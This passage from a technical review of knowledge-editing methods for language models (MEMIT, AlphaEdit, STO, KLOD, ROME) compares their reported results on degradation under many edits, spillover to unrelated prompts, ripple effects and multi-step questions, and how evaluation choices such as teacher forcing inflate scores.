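where $\lambda_1$ is the weight given to new facts. In the two-key example, this returns 8.4 for A and −2.8 for B, exactly as when MEMIT solves for both together, even though B arrives later. The editor doesn't need to store the individual facts, because $A_j$ contains everything it needs to know about their keys. It does need a copy of the original model. AlphaEdit also takes account of earlier keys, but the match with a batch requires every key and target to come from the original weights rather than from a model that earlier edits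 have changed.

Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the size of the edited matrix. If the editing method doesn't account for earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to their number. If it includes their keys, the limit grows only logarithmically, and with the batch-equivalent rule it stays constant. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that keys and required changes stay below a fixed size, which can fail as a model approaches collapse.

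The editors ranked in the same order in experiments on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically degraded within a few hundred edits, those that included earlier keys lasted for thousands, and the batch-equivalent versions did best over the full 10,000. Trimming each update after computing it, as several other methods do, delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

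After the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the new object was the top prediction for 98.8% of edits. This fell to 91.3% after 10,000 edits. Success on reworded prompts was much lower, falling from 54.4% to 49.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. The score for unrelated prompts was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, but the results table gives no figure for the unedited model, so most of the shortfall may have existed before the first edit.

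The weights kept growing in this test. In layer 4, their overall size rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, though growth slowed towards the end. This may be because the equivalence is exact only for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets. The experiments edited five or six layers, and changes to the lower ones affect the inputs to the higher ones.

### Sparser targets

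Another way to reduce interference is to change what the editor asks the layer to produce. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, write the update for fact $a$ as $\Delta_a = r_a v_a^\top$. Here $r_a$ is the required change in the layer's output, and $v_a$ depends on the fact's key and the key statistics. For two facts, they measure interference by the overlap between the updates:

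$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a^\top r_b)(v_a^\top v_b)$$

The overlap is zero if the required changes have nothing in common, even when the keys are similar. MEMIT finds each target separately, so it can't compare $r_a$ with $r_b$ during the search. Chen and colleagues' method, sparse target optimisation (STO), instead adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in $r_a$, which pushes its less useful entries towards zero. Two changes that each use few entries are less likely to use the same ones.

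Facts can still interfere with each other when their overlap is zero, because update $a$ changes the output for key $k_b$ by $r_a(v_a^\top k_b)$, whatever $r_b$ is. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why updates add up to a large change in the weights than for guaranteeing that an individual fact survives.

Chen and colleagues tested STO by writing 2,000 facts in a single batch, so their results don't cover edits made in sequence. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, 99.9% of CounterFact edits produced the exact new object with STO, compared with 92.3% with MEMIT. On prompts that the edits should not have affected, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's 70.0% of the time with STO and 41.9% with MEMIT. STO reduced the average overlap between required changes by more than half, while making the targets only slightly less effective at producing the new objects.

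In GPT-2 XL, STO alone did about as well as AlphaEdit on exact answers (87.6% and 86.8%), and combining them raised the score to 99.2%, so the methods are complementary. STO's lead over MEMIT in the same model widened when Chen and colleagues increased the number of facts to 5,000 and 10,000.

### Layers taken over from MEMIT

These later papers describe locating a fact as the first step of editing, but they mostly reuse layers chosen in earlier work. Fang and colleagues took layers 13 to 17 for GPT-2 XL and 3 to 8 for GPT-J from MEMIT's settings, and used layers 4 to 8 for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues took the same three ranges from earlier work and also applied the Llama range to Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues kept MEMIT's layers so that only the targets would differ. The choice of layers for GPT-J is therefore still based on 2022 traces averaged over 501 facts. Suitable layers differ between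 models, so some of the reported failures may come from editing the wrong ones.

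## Testing what else the edit changed

Suppose an editor uses ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a language model. The edited model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and after two rewordings, and it still places the Louvre in Paris. The edit therefore passes CounterFact's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood tests. Later tests add questions about the Louvre that first mention the tower, questions about which country the tower is in, and checks on how the model's answer continues after "Rome". Edits with nearly perfect CounterFact scores often fail these later tests.

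### Mentioning the tower before another question

The neighbourhood prompt "The Louvre is in the city of" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edited layer never receives the tower's key. CounterFact+ puts the edited statement first: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. The Louvre is in the city of". The edited layer then adds its new value at "Tower", and attention can carry that value to the end of the prompt, where it favours "Rome" even though the sentence to be completed is about the Louvre.

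*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* compares the two kinds of prompt after single edits, scoring each kind by the share of prompts for which the model preferred the true object.

| Model | Editor | Original prompts | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
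| GPT-J | None | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited models also do worse with the statement in front, possibly because language models tend to repeat text from the prompt. The gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts is therefore a better measure of the damage from an edit. For ROME, this gap grows from 2 points to 38 in GPT-2 XL and from 4 to 30 in GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning now does best of the three editors, but its edits carry over to fewer rewordings, so part of its advantage may come from making weaker edits.

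The paper calls this problem "loud facts". In its example, ROME edited GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave "Vatican" a higher score than before. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* attributes such side effects to an edited signal so strong that it suppresses other information in the vector. ROME's search for a value does little to prevent this, because it doesn't penalize "Rome" as the answer to an unrelated question.

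### Changes to words other than "Paris" and "Rome"

The neighbourhood score compares only two words. Suppose that after "The Louvre is in the city of", the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Rome" 1%, while the edited model gives "Florence" 50%, "Paris" 3% and "Rome" 2%. The edited model passes the test because "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", although it would now answer "Florence".

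Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, instead compare the model's most likely next tokens before and after an edit:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k'|}{k}$$

where $S_k$ and $S_k'$ are the sets of the $k$ most likely tokens in the original and edited models. With $k=1$, the Louvre prompt above scores 0, because "Florence" has replaced "Paris" at the top.

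They used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts from a version of CounterFact into Llama 3 8B Instruct in one batch. At MEMIT's usual setting, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most likely next token changed on 23.2% of the prompts. They then varied the weight that MEMIT gives to old associations by a factor of 10,000. The neighbourhood score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, but the share of prompts whose most likely next token stayed the same ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

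The usual preservation score on zsRE, the older question-answering benchmark, was even less informative. It rose from 38.6% to 47.8% after edits with PMET, a method related to MEMIT, although only 13.1% of the top predictions stayed the same. Perhaps the edits taught the model the format of the benchmark's answers. Separately, Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the unedited Llama 3 agreed with the benchmark's answers to 2,000 preservation questions. Llama 3 agreed on about a third. The usual score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it depended very little on whether the model knew the answer.

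The new measure has the opposite weakness, because a changed prediction isn't always an error. A model that switches from "Paris" to "the" might go on to write "the French capital". The overlap followed the weight on old associations more closely than the older scores did, which is unsurprising because that weight limits changes to the layer's outputs, including those that don't affect whether an answer is correct. The results also come from a batch of 2,000 edits, and a single edit would probably change fewer predictions.

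An edit can also disturb the probabilities of the other possible answers to its own prompt. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of about 80% and "Lyon" about 20%. An edit could give "Rome" 90%, "Paris" 8% and "Lyon" 2%, which keeps the ratio between the old answers. Another edit could give "Rome" 90% and "Milan" 10%. The standard training loss is the same for both edits because it depends only on the probability of the new answer.

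*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does distinguish between them. It leaves out the new answer, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and penalises their KL divergence from the original model's. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt, and stops pushing up the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the KL divergence among the other answers on the edit prompts was 0.147 with KLOD, 5.596 with AlphaEdit and 8.967 with LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method that KLOD builds on. KLOD also left 44.8% of predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts unchanged, compared with 15.8% for AlphaEdit and 1.9% for LocFT-BF. Without its penalty on the other answers, KLOD left only 9.2% unchanged, which is good evidence that disturbing these answers contributes to damage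 on other prompts.

Even with KLOD, more than half of those predictions changed, though some of this reflects the accumulated damage from thousands of edits. KLOD's edits also carried over to rewordings less often than LocFT-BF's (47.4% against 55.8%). When Jeong and colleagues let the new answer's probability approach 1, success on rewordings rose to 62.4%, but the share of unchanged predictions fell to 19.5%. In the Eiffel Tower example, keeping the old ratios would also leave "Paris" as the most likely answer after "Rome", which may not suit someone who wants to erase the old fact.

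### Facts that should follow from the move

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such implied changes "ripple effects" and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for testing them. The table illustrates four of its six tests with the Eiffel Tower example. The scores are averages over the benchmark's own edits to GPT-2 XL.

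| What the test checks | Prompt after the Eiffel Tower edit | Expected answer | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | Italy | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new object | The river that flows through the Eiffel Tower's city is the | Tiber | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| A route from another subject | The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in the city of | Rome | 37.7% | 39.1% |
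| An unrelated fact about the subject | The Eiffel Tower was completed in the year | 1889 | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Cohen and colleagues included only edits that had succeeded, and they checked beforehand that the model could produce the facts each question relied on. Missing knowledge of which river flows through Rome therefore can't explain an edited model's failure to name it. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because its right answers are the ones the model gave before the edit, and ROME lost more than 60% of them.

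The fifth test uses another name for the subject, such as "La Tour Eiffel", and every editor scored at least 86.8% on it. This is much better than the synonym results of Niu and colleagues, possibly because many of Wikidata's alternative names are variants of the original. The sixth test applies to relations with several correct objects. If an edit lists a new architect for the Eiffel Tower, the model should still be able to name the existing ones.

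For a landmark as famous as the Eiffel Tower, an edit's logical consequences may be especially hard to get right. ROME edits to GPT-J passed 53.8% of the tests of logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that would need to change.

The edited models often failed without returning to the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the original answer in 27% of cases, avoided answering in 31% (with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery"), and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 42%. The edits may have damaged the old knowledge without replacing it with a consistent alternative.

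Which kind of ripple effect is hardest depends on the editor. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the most challenging kind, which matches the scores for ROME and MEMIT. But MEND, the trained editing network, scored 39.1% on logical consequences and at most 17.0% on the two tests that combine facts.

### Why a change to one key does not spread

A prompt such as "The most famous tower in Rome is the" has a different subject, Rome, and so produces a different key, for which ROME leaves the layer's output nearly unchanged. This helps preserve the model's existing facts about Rome, but it also keeps the edit from adding the Eiffel Tower to the city's landmarks. ROME's edits therefore work in only one direction, a limit that Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

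In two-step questions, the model must also find the intermediate answer early enough to use it. To name the river in the Eiffel Tower's city, it must first recall "Rome" and then look up the river in the remaining layers. If the edit supplies "Rome" too late, the layers that store the fact about the Tiber have already run. In the prompt about the tower named after Gustave Eiffel, the edited fact is the second step. The model must first identify the tower, and if it does so above the edited layer, that layer never receives the tower's key.

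*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models on such multi-step questions. After edits that reflected real-world changes, GPT-J could state the new facts almost perfectly with every editor except fine-tuning. Its accuracy on multi-step questions was still well below the unedited model's, and it fell further when more facts were edited at once. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped substantially. Once it has written "Rome", it can treat the next step like any other question about Rome.

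*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports how the choice of layer to edit affects answers to two-step questions from *MQuAKE*. The experiments applied ROME to GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and used prompts that discouraged written reasoning.

| Edited step | Edited layer | Edited fact, reworded | Other step | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
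| First | 20 | 31.7% | 91.2% | 3.3% |
| Second | 5 | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |
| Second | 20 | 28.1% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

With the first step edited at layer 5, the model should answer both steps correctly on their own in about 84% of cases if success on each is independent, yet it answers only 28.3% of the two-step questions. Moving that edit to layer 20 lowers this to 3.3%, but the drop could be due largely to the late edit's failure on reworded questions. The second step gives better evidence that timing matters. Moving its edit from layer 5 to layer 20 also makes it much less reliable on reworded questions, but success on two-step questions rises from 3.9% to 10.0%. A late edit is apparently more useful when the model has to identify the subject first.

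The same paper tests writing the fact into several layers. With copies in six layers between 5 and 20, success on two-step questions rose from 3.9% to 39.8% when the edited fact was the second step, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% when it was the first. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the object of a second-step fact is also the answer to the whole question, so a model that answered "Rome" to everything would score well. Accuracy on the unedited first step fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, which suggests that this happened. On 100 CounterFact records, the neighbourhood score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

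### Letting the model finish its answer

Many editing tests use teacher forcing to score answers of several tokens. For each token, the tester supplies the correct tokens before it and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Suppose the target for the Eiffel Tower is "Rome, Italy", which is three tokens counting the comma, and the edit has failed completely. Without teacher forcing, the model would write "Paris, France". With it, the model gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "Rome" and the model correctly predicts the comma. Given "Rome,", it predicts "Italy", as it could have before the edit. The failed edit therefore scores two tokens out of three.

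When the target is a single token such as "Rome", teacher forcing makes no difference. Most CounterFact targets are like this. Jeong and colleagues found that only 40 of 3,000 had more than one token, compared with 2,313 of 3,000 in zsRE. However, testers often also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that writes "Rome, the capital of France" passes because its first word is correct.

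Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from three ordinary question-answering datasets. The table shows how often ROME's edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded as the test became more realistic, one step at a time. The prompt was either the bare question or the question with task instructions.

| How the tester scores the answer | Question alone | With instructions |
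|---|---|---|
| Supplies correct tokens, cuts the output to length, counts matching tokens | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Lets the model use its own tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Also has a language model judge the answer | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Also lets the model continue until it stops | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Letting the model continue lowers the score more than all the other changes combined. Edited models often gave the correct answer, then repeated it, added irrelevant information or contradicted it. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of this may not be caused by editing. Llama 3 8B appears to be the base model here, which isn't trained to answer a question and stop, so it might also ramble before an edit. The smaller drop with instructions fits this explanation.

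CounterFact edits held up better. In Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 99.9% on the usual test to 87.7% on the realistic one. The largest drops were for GRACE, from 100% to 0.8%, and WISE, from 80.7% to 21.2%. Both methods add separate memory components to the model instead of overwriting a fact in its existing weights. GRACE scored slightly higher than ROME on the usual test, even though its edits almost always failed in free generation.

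### What a false fact leaves open

How much these failures matter depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who maintains a model needs it to use the new fact in ordinary conversation and to change whatever follows from that fact. A researcher who edits a model to test where it recalls a fact needs less, because the edited layer may have supplied the tower's city even if the model can't name the Tiber. Getting from the city to its river depends on other parts of the model.

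Spillover also makes it harder for researchers to locate facts. If mentioning the Eiffel Tower makes "Rome" a more likely answer to any question, the edit may have created a general bias towards "Rome". Its success would then be weak evidence of where the model had stored the tower's location.

Some expected consequences are also debatable. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it there after the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, or it may always have been in Rome and the fair was there too. The edit doesn't settle this, so a test that accepts only one answer would be scoring the model on a guess. Cohen and colleagues limit the problem by using 54 relations with hand-written rules and testing only facts within two steps of the edit. They concede that it is unclear how to decide automatically which more distant facts an edit should change.

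This ambiguity can't explain most of the failures. Of the 4,000 edits in the benchmark's statistics, 2,000 are real facts that had only recently entered Wikidata, and real facts have definite consequences. Editors that change the weights still averaged only 38% to 66% across the benchmark. Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, using a sentence that began "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points on average in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models could often work out the expected consequences from the prompt, so the questions usually had an answer they could find.
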